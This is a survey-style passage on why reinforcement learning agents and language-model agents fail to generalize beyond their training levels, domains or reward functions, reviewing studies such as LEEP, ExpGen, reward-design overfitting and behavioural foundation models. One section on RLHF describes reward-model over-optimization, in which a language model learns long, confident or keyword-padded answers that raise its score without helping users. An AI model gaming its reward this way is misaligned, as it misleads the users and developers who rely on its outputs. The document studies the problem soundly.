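The first rule fails badly because an agent that wrongly says "shirt" will say "shirt" 19 more times. The second draws each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, which Ghosh and colleagues show is the best rule for an agent without memory. All three rules are perfect in training, so the training return doesn't favour the third. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to play the game with real clothing images, and it learned the first rule. It did worse on new images than otherwise identical agents that guessed at random or ruled labels out after a mistake.

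Formally, the training levels D leave several possible environments M that fit everything the agent has seen, with probabilities P(M|D). Each would give the same results on the training levels but different results on new ones. At test time, the agent is in one of these environments without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. The picture or map may contain everything a perfect agent would need, but this agent can't yet interpret it. If the initial beliefs are right, a policy's expected return on the test levels is its average return over the possible environments:

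J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D)

The best policy by this measure usually needs memory, because each failed attempt gives the agent evidence about which environment it is in. The policy may choose actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments, as the zookeeper does when it looks through the windows. An ordinary entropy bonus isn't a reliable substitute, because it encourages randomness everywhere, whereas a mouse should move decisively in mazes it understands and try alternatives only where it is unsure.

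Ghosh and colleagues approximate this policy with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. With two policies, if one gives "left" 90% and "right" 10% at an unfamiliar junction and the other gives the reverse, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. Because it chooses randomly, a mouse that follows it may hesitate but won't keep walking into the same wall.

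With 200 training levels per game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO ended with a lower return on new levels than its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Averaging four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so averaging explains only part of the gain. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate what the agent doesn't know.

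### What regularization, data augmentation and more levels achieve

Regularization covers techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental details. Cobbe and colleagues tried several on 500 CoinRun levels:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using each batch's averages
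- data augmentation, in this case covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours

All four helped, though dropout helped less than L2. Combining the other three worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Random actions or a larger entropy bonus helped more than any of these methods. This is consistent with the finding by Ghosh and colleagues that such randomness can fail.

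Training on more levels was still the most dependable remedy. Going from 500 levels to 2,000 raised IMPALA-CNN's success on new levels from 80% to 91%, and unlimited levels raised it to 98%. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats an agent trained on unlimited levels as the gold standard for methods that have only 500. But designers who can't easily generate more levels have to rely on better algorithms. Raileanu and Fergus compared several across all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. Scores in this table are scaled so that PPO's is 100.

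| Method | Main idea | Training levels | New levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rand-FM | Distort images with a random network layer | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limit the information that reaches the policy and add noise | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Train on blends of two observations | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | Replay the levels with the most left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Make policy and value ignore image changes | 118.9 | 139.7 |
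| PPG | Train policy and value in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC | Separate policy and value, and hide progress through the level | 132.2 | 163.7 |

UCB-DrAC, which uses data augmentation, did well, but the poor result of Rand-FM shows that distorting images can also do harm. Part of the improvement on new levels comes from better learning. PPG, for example, was designed to learn from less data, not to generalize, and it still came second. IDAAC scored lower than PPG on training levels but higher on new ones, which is better evidence of reduced overfitting.

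### Language model agents trained on one domain

Developers of language model agents face a similar problem on a larger scale. They can build training environments for only a few domains, such as shopping or household tasks, but users may ask for almost anything. A new domain changes the tools, observations and goals, so it tests much more than a new level from the same generator does.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of four domains at a time and tested it on the other three. The domains, all with states given as text, were WebShop (a simulated online store), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The table gives results for a model that had first learned from example solutions in every domain except Sokoban. The last column gives the average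 change in success rate across the three test domains.

| Training domain | Average characters per state | Average steps per episode | Success in that domain, before and after | Average change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% → 38.2% | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% → 49.8% | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% → 67.0% | −4.7 points |
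| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% → 82.5% | −6.7 points |

Training on any one domain made the model worse on the others, so it lost existing skills as well as failing to transfer new ones. Liu and colleagues link smaller losses to two properties of the training domain, more information in each state and more complex planning. They measure state information in characters and planning complexity by average episode length, counting every failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban combine long states with long episodes, while WebShop has short episodes and ALFWorld has short states.

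The realism of the training environment mattered less. Training on ALFWorld reduced success in SciWorld from 18% to 10%, while training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle that resembles SciWorld much less, reduced it only to 13%.

Four domains are too few to establish which property matters. In the table, the model also improved most on ALFWorld and least on SciWorld, so another possible explanation is that it loses more general skill the more it specializes. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer on SciWorld and Sokoban. The gain on Sokoban rose to 68 points, more than the 61 on ALFWorld, yet SciWorld and Sokoban both kept their places in the top two for performance elsewhere.

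They also changed the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in half of the training episodes. An ALFWorld state might mention that a wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. After training on WebShop with such text, the model succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% after training without it. The combined success rate on other domains rose in all six comparisons, though some individual results fell. This experiment is much better evidence than the correlation across four domains, and its result resembles what Cobbe and colleagues found when they covered parts of the CoinRun screen.

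Removing step-by-step reasoning also hurt generalisation. After training on ALFWorld, the model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning but only 1.0% without it. Yet in a model that had not learned from the example solutions, removing reasoning raised success on ALFWorld itself from 73% to 77%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without reasoning learned shortcuts that worked only in its training domain. Learning from the example solutions also helped preserve performance in the domains they covered. After training on Sokoban, success on WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had learned from them, and from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model that had not. But performance on Sokoban, which the examples did not cover, became more vulnerable to later training.

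### From eight domains to two

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result with agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They sorted about 3,500 training environments into eight domains, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some or all of them, and tested every version on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight. The table gives the share of tasks solved. The two-domain version was trained only on debugging and systems tasks, so the last three columns show domains it never practised in reinforcement learning.

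| Training domains | All tasks | Data | Graph | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 32.3% | 29.2% | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| Eight | 53.9% | 56.9% | 68.8% | 40.6% |
| Six | 55.2% | 50.8% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| Four | 53.6% | 53.8% | 68.8% | 40.6% |
| Two | 49.2% | 47.7% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

Cutting the domains from eight to four made almost no difference overall. With two domains, the model kept more than three quarters of the improvement. The drop of about 5 points may come from having fewer environments rather than less variety, since the two domains contained only about 800. The results for single domains are noisy because each has only about 40 test tasks on average.

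Yao and colleagues explain the transfer by distinguishing skills, such as using a particular command, from behaviours, such as checking a result before finishing. In their account, the model mostly acquires skills before reinforcement learning, which then teaches it behaviours that are useful in any domain. A classifier that predicted success from the agent's behaviours alone ranked a random solved task above a random unsolved one 74% of the time. Predicting from skills alone worked little better than chance.

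That doesn't prove the behaviours cause success. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the agent for checking its work, it checked more often but solved no more tasks. Penalizing it for repeating itself did raise its scores.

The two studies also use "domain" differently. Yao and colleagues' domains all share a command line, and their model had already learned from 78,000 varied examples of command-line use. Liu and colleagues' agents had to move between a shop, a puzzle and a laboratory, each with its own actions and way of describing the state. A few training domains may therefore be enough when new tasks use the same tools, but Liu and colleagues' results don't suggest that they are enough when the tools also change.

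## How agents overfit to one reward function

Overfitting to a reward function can mean two things. An agent trained with one reward on a few levels can memorise the behaviour that earns it on each level, such as the route to the cheese, and then do badly on new levels. Designers can also adjust a reward until it suits one learning algorithm, and it may then work badly with another algorithm or different settings, even on the same levels.

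### Exploring is harder to memorise than reaching the cheese

Many of the remedies in the previous section teach an agent to ignore irrelevant details. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) show in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* that an agent can memorise levels even without such details. They hid the walls and the cheese in Procgen's Maze and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them, presumably by bumping into walls until it could tell from the blocked moves which maze it was in. In new mazes, it did about as well as a random policy.

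They then trained agents to explore, with no reward for the cheese. The aim was to spread each episode evenly over the reachable states, which means maximizing the entropy

H = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of the episode that the agent spends in state s. A mouse that divides its time equally among 100 squares has an entropy of log 100, or 4.6, while one that moves back and forth between two squares has an entropy of 0.7. This is different from policy entropy. A mouse that moves at random has the highest possible policy entropy but may spend most of the episode near its starting square.

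Because d(s) is hard to compute from images, Zisselman and colleagues rewarded the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens. The reward at each step was the logarithm of the distance between the current screen, shrunk to 21 × 21 pixels, and one of the most similar screens from earlier in the same episode. The comparison restarts each episode, so this reward doesn't fade during training, unlike the exploration bonuses described earlier. In Maze, the agent learned to visit every reachable square and avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode.

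The table compares the generalization gaps of these agents with those of agents trained on the game's own reward. Both kinds of agent were trained on 200 levels.

| Game | Gap when exploring | Gap when seeking the game's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

In Maze, the exploring agent scored close to the best possible score on its training levels, so the small gap doesn't come from poor performance everywhere. Zisselman and colleagues estimated the best possible score with a hand-written rule that follows the wall.

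Zisselman and colleagues explain this by arguing that the best way to explore a level doesn't depend on where the reward is. An exploring policy therefore gains nothing by memorising the positions of the cheese in 200 mazes, whereas a reward-seeking policy can memorise 200 routes. This argument doesn't cover the walls, which an exploring policy could still memorise. They leave open whether exploring policies are also less sensitive to changes in how a level works.

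### ExpGen explores when its policies disagree

An exploring policy is useless by itself if it avoids the cheese. Zisselman and colleagues' algorithm, ExpGen, combines one exploring policy with ten policies that each learned to earn the game's reward. On a new level, it works as follows:

1. Each of the ten reward-seeking policies proposes an action.
2. If enough of them propose the same action, the agent takes it.
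3. If they don't agree, the agent follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, then asks the ten again.

Disagreement among the ten policies is a sign that the training levels didn't determine what to do in that situation. Exploring may then bring the agent to a place where the policies agree. The agent explores for a random number of steps because a fixed number could trap it in a loop, where exploration takes it out of a square and the ten policies send it straight back.

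LEEP, the algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues described earlier, also uses several policies, but it acts more randomly when they disagree. Random steps cover a maze slowly, so a policy trained to explore should do better. The table shows average scores on new levels of some Procgen games after training on 200 levels. ExpGen can use any algorithm for its reward-seeking policies, and the last two columns show it with PPO and with IDAAC.

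| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

A score of 8.3 in Maze means the agent solved 83% of new mazes. ExpGen helped most in Maze and Heist, where the right route depends on the layout of the level. In BigFish, where levels differ mainly in appearance, IDAAC did much better than PPO, and adding ExpGen to IDAAC made no difference. ExpGen combined with PPO beat LEEP in 15 of the 16 games and plain PPO in 13, but scored lower than plain PPO in Leaper and Plunder. No method did well in Dodgeball, where the best score was 4.2.

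ExpGen's gain doesn't come only from less overfitting. In Heist, it also raised the score on training levels from 6.1 to 9.4, so exploring when uncertain helped even on familiar levels. Zisselman and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a single policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. The best version beat PPO on new mazes but did worse than ExpGen.

Exploring an unfamiliar level can be dangerous. A mouse that enters the wrong corridor loses a few seconds, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase may fall down it. Zisselman and colleagues suggest making several estimates of each action's advantage and avoiding actions that are bad according to all of them. But those estimates would come from the same training levels, so they might miss a danger that never occurred there.

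The policies can also agree on the wrong goal. If all ten had learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese, they would agree on that in a new maze too, and ExpGen would follow them.

### Training reward that doesn't carry over in language models

A language model can also earn reward on its training problems in ways that don't help with new ones. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for this by removing parts of what training had changed. A model's weights form large matrices, and a standard decomposition splits the change in each matrix, ΔW, into a sum of simpler ones:

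ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms run from largest to smallest, and each has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Earlier research had found that the first term, scaled up to the size of the whole change, gave a model nearly all the reasoning ability it had gained from reinforcement learning.

Ye and colleagues therefore interrupted training every ten steps, kept only the first term of the change so far, and continued from there. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle and an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reached a clearly higher training reward than the interrupted version, but the two differed only slightly in accuracy on test problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that the other terms mostly raised the reward on the training problems. They call this implicit reward overfitting, which a researcher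 could not detect from test accuracy alone.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from two fairly small models and compares average reward in training batches with accuracy on test problems, which are different measures. A cleaner test would score both versions of each model the same way on both sets of problems. Ye and colleagues also propose that this overfitting explains Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones at large k. Training reward and test accuracy curves can't establish that, because they don't show which problems a model can solve in many tries.

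The discarded terms also had some use. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues kept only the first term of the change in models that had finished training. A 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86.6 to 82.2 on a safety benchmark, from 68.3 to 64.5 on a knowledge test and from 53.4 to 46.7 on following instructions. They therefore don't recommend the procedure as a way to train models. Some of the damage may come from scaling up the first term, which the procedure does while removing the others.

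### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Agents learn slowly when the only reward is for final success, so designers add smaller rewards along the way and adjust them by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward with the algorithm and settings on which the designer tested it, but does worse than that reward over a wider range of algorithms and settings.

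Overfitting to one reward function has been studied in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A designer chooses a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true score corresponds to rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, respectively.

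Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 sets of rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each set. They judged each set by the true score its agents accumulated over all of training, so a set did well if its agents learned quickly. They then repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates. For other algorithms, which take longer to train, they used 107 sets that experts had written.

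Two experiments were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of rewards that both experiments rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
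| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | −0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.07, the two experiments agree on which of two rewards is better only 53.5% of the time, ignoring ties. A designer who picked the better reward at a discount factor of 0.99 would have learned almost nothing about which was better at 0.8. The highest correlation was between PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient algorithms. For both, the best reward was the true score itself.

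One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further training runs, its average total was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. One possible reason is the size of the values the agent has to learn. An endless series of −1 rewards is worth −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at 0.99 and −5 at 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near 0, they have to change much more at 0.99.

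Retesting was important because Booth and colleagues had picked out the most extreme differences among thousands of rewards, and some of those would be due to luck. For example, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and only 107 with A2C in the original ten runs. The difference was smaller but still large in 30 new runs, where the range for the average was about 95,000 to 183,000 with DDQN and at most 59,000 with A2C.

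### What experts did in an hour

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to train the best agent they could for this game in an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score, yet 97% of participants wrote a more detailed reward, and they tried four different rewards on average. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

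Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted. That figure depends on a loose definition, which counted a participant as overfitting if any reward they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000, out of a highest conceivable total of a million, with any one of three standard algorithms. With several rewards and three algorithms, there were many chances for such a difference to appear. The rank correlations are stronger evidence, although they too come from a single small game.

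Overfitting makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Suppose a team tunes its reward while using a new algorithm, then finds that an older algorithm learns more slowly with the same reward. The older algorithm may be worse, or the reward may not suit it. Researchers would reduce this problem by spending equal effort tuning the reward for each algorithm and judging all of them by the true score.

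Another mistake was to submit a reward under which the best behaviour was wrong in at least some layouts, which 53% of participants did. One participant thought that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it 0.3 per step, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants judged how good each state was separately, without adding up what the agent could earn by staying there. An agent that stays at the water has correctly learned to maximize a bad reward, so it hasn't overfitted. The same is true of the mouse that paced back and forth in the first section.

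### Over-optimizing a reward model

Learned rewards make this kind of mistake harder to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model, but those scores only approximate what users want.

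Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model does worse on new examples than on its training examples by the same measure, while an over-optimized model keeps improving on the training measure after that measure stops matching the real aim. Typically, answers first get better for users, then get worse while their scores still rise. The model may learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the score.

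Suppose a model's answers to the training questions score 90. If its answers to new questions score only 60, it has overfitted. If the answers to new questions also score 90 but users like them less than the answers it gave halfway through training, it has over-optimized the reward model. Training on more questions would help with overfitting, while fixing over-optimization requires a better reward model or less training against the current one. Ye and colleagues' result concerns overfitting, because a program checks both the training and the test answers against known solutions.

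The two problems can overlap, because a reward model can itself overfit to the human choices it learned from. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of these choices in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model on the scores of one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the first reward model's scores no longer carried over to the second's. This check finds only errors that the two reward models don't share. If the people who made the choices generally favoured long answers, both reward models would learn the same bias and the check would not reveal it.

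Developers can limit over-optimization by penalizing the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, or by combining several reward models. Lambert considers some over-optimization unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model.

### Preparing for many rewards at once

Another approach, zero-shot reinforcement learning, first trains an agent on experience without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent has to produce a good policy immediately, with no more than a simple calculation. Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with zero-shot generalization, which usually means coping with new levels under the same reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses the first term more broadly, for new tasks and new environments.

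Most of these models describe each state by a list of d numbers, its features φ(s), and assume that every reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = φ(s) · z

The list of weights, z, identifies the task. The model also learns how much of each feature a policy will encounter in future, with later steps discounted. These totals are called successor features, ψ, and they give the value of an action for any task:

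Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · z

For example, suppose one feature is 1 at the cheese, another is 1 in a puddle, and γ = 0.9. A short route passes through a puddle after 5 steps and reaches the cheese after 10. A long route avoids the puddle and reaches the cheese after 15 steps.

| | Cheese feature | Puddle feature | Value if only cheese matters, z = (1, 0) | Value if puddles cost 0.5, z = (1, −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
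| Short route | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Long route | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The agent learns a single policy that takes a representation of the reward, z, as an input, and it trains on many randomly chosen values of z. When the reward changes, the agent switches to the long route without further training. Such a policy can't succeed by memorising one route per maze, because each maze calls for different routes under different rewards. But researchers mostly test these models with new rewards in a familiar environment, so the results below don't show that they would also do better on new levels.

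To find z for a new reward, the usual method takes a sample of states with known rewards and minimizes the average of

(φ(s) · z − r(s))²

Fitting the task vector z by least squares can go wrong when high rewards are rare. If 10 states out of 1,000 have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average error of only 0.01, but it gives the agent no information about where to go. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least-squares solution and adjusts z to raise the predicted rewards of good states above those of the others. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate over five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. With one kind of features, the success rate was 39.1%, about the same as the 37.7% of an agent trained specifically to reach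 goals.

These success rates are low, but the approach already works on a real robot for simpler movements. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a single policy that lets a humanoid robot copy motions, reach given poses and maximize new rewards without retraining.

### The limits set by features and data

A model can't represent a reward that depends on something its features leave out. If the features describe only a mouse's position, for example, the model can't represent a reward for moving fast. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features by predicting the features of the next state. This objective has a trivial solution, because features that are always 0 are perfectly predictable. The features of different states became more and more alike, though they didn't collapse completely, and this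 reduced the range of rewards they could express. A penalty that keeps the features distinct prevented this and improved the average return.

Adding features isn't a reliable fix. In one of Tu and colleagues' maze tasks, the usual way of finding z succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500. They kept the number of sampled rewards the same, so the larger model may have overfitted to that sample. Their method still succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500 features.

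BFM-Zero's training included no contact with objects, so it had never practiced tasks such as opening doors. In simulation, *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless got the same policy to climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and open a door while carrying a cube. This took no retraining, but it did require defining a score for each stage of a task and searching in a simulator for a suitable sequence of z values. This suggests that the policy could already produce many of the necessary movements, although a single calculation from a reward wasn't enough to find them.

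The agent may also have to discover what the reward is. If the reward is a user's reaction, for example, nobody can list it in advance for a sample of states. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the model explore by choosing values of z that it predicts will earn a high return or lead to features it is still uncertain about. In a 9 × 9 grid, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. When the features recorded only which region of the grid the agent was in, it had no reason to visit the far corners of a region.

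Finally, the model can learn only from the states and actions in its data. Jeen removed every move to the left from a dataset for a simple maze and tested agents on reaching two goals. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a version that lowered the values of actions missing from the data reached both. In general, the standard method's value estimates rose as the data became scarcer or less varied, even though its returns were low. Jajoo and colleagues' method avoids evaluating actions missing from the data when it learns features, and it did better than earlier methods in five of six tasks with narrow datasets.

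Cautious estimates can't replace data from states the agent never visited. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the data must include the states that the best policies for later tasks would visit, although those tasks are unknown during training. Its method therefore keeps trying the behaviours that are rarest in the data so far. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) instead send the agent where the model's value estimates are most uncertain. Their agents learned good policies from less data than agents using other exploration methods.

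## Why exploring more than the training task requires helps on new levels

ExpGen explores when it is unsure what to do on a new level. Exploring more during training can also help, even after the agent has found the best route through every training level. An agent that follows only those routes sees a small part of each level, where an irrelevant detail can perfectly predict the right move.

### A background colour that predicts the best move

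Weltevrede and colleagues demonstrate this with a cross-shaped grid. Reaching the centre gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. The agent can also step directly from the end of one arm to the end of a neighbouring arm.

The best policy goes directly to the centre. For example, if the agent starts at the top of the blue level, every correct move is "down". Each arm has two squares besides the centre, so the best routes on the four levels cover eight states. In all eight, the colour alone determines the best move.

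An agent that explores can reach all eight squares on each of the four levels, for a total of 32 states. On the blue level, "up", "down", "left" and "right" are each the best move in two squares. Guessing the best move from the colour would be right only 25% of the time, so the agent has to learn to use its position instead.

PPO, which learns only from data its current policy has just collected, solved all four training levels but often failed when the background was white. Over 100 random seeds, an agent that kept training on the other squares learned more slowly but did much better on white. Weltevrede and colleagues compare the extra states to data augmentation. The same square in four colours works like four recoloured copies of one picture with the same correct answer.

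### Habits that fail off the usual path

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a related problem, policy confounding, in which the agent's own policy creates the spurious correlation. Their main example is a maze with two goals at the far end. A green or purple signal at the start shows which goal gives a reward of 1. The other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it.

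Suppose the agent learns to take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. It can then tell from its position which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. PPO agents that did well without the ice could no longer choose the correct goal.

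Their definition compares two rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent uses, which here is its position. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same comparison for the next state gives a difference. The left side is the reward when the agent has reached that position by following π. On the right, "do" means that something else has put the agent there, so every state with that position counts, including those π never visits. Next to the green goal, the left side is 1, because the agent only comes this way after a green signal. The right side can be 1 or −1.

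Policy confounding can occur even when no signal is hidden. In another of their mazes, the agent always sees its row and column. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent learned to ignore its row and failed when an obstacle forced it into the bottom row.

PPO's return on the altered mazes first rose during training, then fell once the agent settled on a route. DQN did not have this problem, because its replay buffer still held data from many earlier policies. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN's return in the icy maze also fell, but keeping 10% of its moves random throughout training prevented this. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the icy maze, but not in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

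The training maze always contained the states that would have corrected these habits, but the agent had stopped visiting them. Exploration can't break a correlation that holds in every training level, such as the cheese always being in the corner.

Suau and colleagues leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks, but they cite the Sonic agent as an example, since it can rely on the timer only while it keeps to its usual behaviour.

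### Why rare visits need a large influence

PPO's failure is surprising because PPO learns from advantages, which Suau (2025) shows in *Breaking Habits* should weaken policy confounding. In this version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. It normally starts near the key, so it nearly always has it by the time it reaches the last square before the door. In the test, it starts on that square without the key, so moving right earns nothing.

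If a policy makes the best move 90% of the time, the agent has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last square. If the agent estimates values from its location alone, its value for that square is an average over visits with and without the key, which is 0.994. The advantage of an action there is its return minus this average.

| Action on the last square | Return | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
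| Move right with the key | 1 | 0.006 |
| Move right without the key | 0 | −0.994 |

If the algorithm multiplies its updates by the return, every ordinary visit strongly reinforces moving right, and the rare visits without the key do nothing to correct this. If it uses advantages instead, ordinary visits hardly change the policy, while a single visit without the key makes the policy much less likely to move right. Subtracting the average return doesn't change the expected update, so it helps only because each batch is a small sample.

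In all three of the earlier paper's mazes, agents trained on advantages did well off their usual path, while agents trained on returns did badly. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which magnifies the small ones. With this rescaling, PPO failed in Key2Door again. Larger batches helped agents trained on returns in two of the mazes.

Leaving out the rescaling is easy to try, but Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks, because these mazes were built to expose the problem. Advantages also don't guarantee that an agent will learn the right features.

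### New starting squares and new mazes

Weltevrede and colleagues divide new levels into reachable and unreachable ones. A state is reachable if some policy could have encountered it during training, and a level is reachable if it starts in a reachable state. For example, a maze from training with the mouse starting on a new square is reachable, but a maze with different walls is not, because the mouse can't move walls.

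Exploration helps on reachable levels because an agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will succeed on all of these levels, even if it has memorised the actions in a table.

Jiang and colleagues tested this case in a 5 × 5 grid. During training, the agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner, four moves away. Arriving gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.04, so the best return is 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, eight moves from the goal, and the best return is 1.72. An agent that never arrives gets −0.04 on each of 250 steps, a return of −10.

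They compared two Q-learning agents that stored their values in a table, so differences in what a neural network learns can't explain the result. One used ε-greedy exploration. The other chose the action with the highest upper confidence bound, calculated here as

Q(s, a) + c√(log t/N(s, a))

where t is the total number of steps so far and N(s, a) counts tries, as before. They tried ten values of ε and ten of c, ran each 100 times for 1,000 episodes, and compared the values with the best average test returns.

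Both agents quickly learned the best route from the usual corner. From the new corner, the ε-greedy agent did much worse, and its results varied widely between runs. The agent with the upper confidence bound reliably found the best route, with almost no variation.

More random moves didn't close the gap, as even the best ε, 0.9, was still far behind, and it was the highest value tested. The best c was 45. With that c, an action tried 100 times has a bonus of 13.7 after 10,000 steps. This is much more than any return in this grid, so the agent tries all the actions in a square about equally often. Trying them equally helps because the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every value right is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its least-tried action. The rule is myopic, as explained earlier, but that does little harm in a grid of 25 squares.

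The learning algorithm also mattered. With ε-greedy exploration, Sarsa(λ), which updates values along the whole episode instead of one step at a time, did better than Q-learning but worse than agents that explored using the upper confidence bound. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7 × 7 grid where wind blew the agent two squares off course 40% of the time, but only during testing.

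### Exploring only where more data would help

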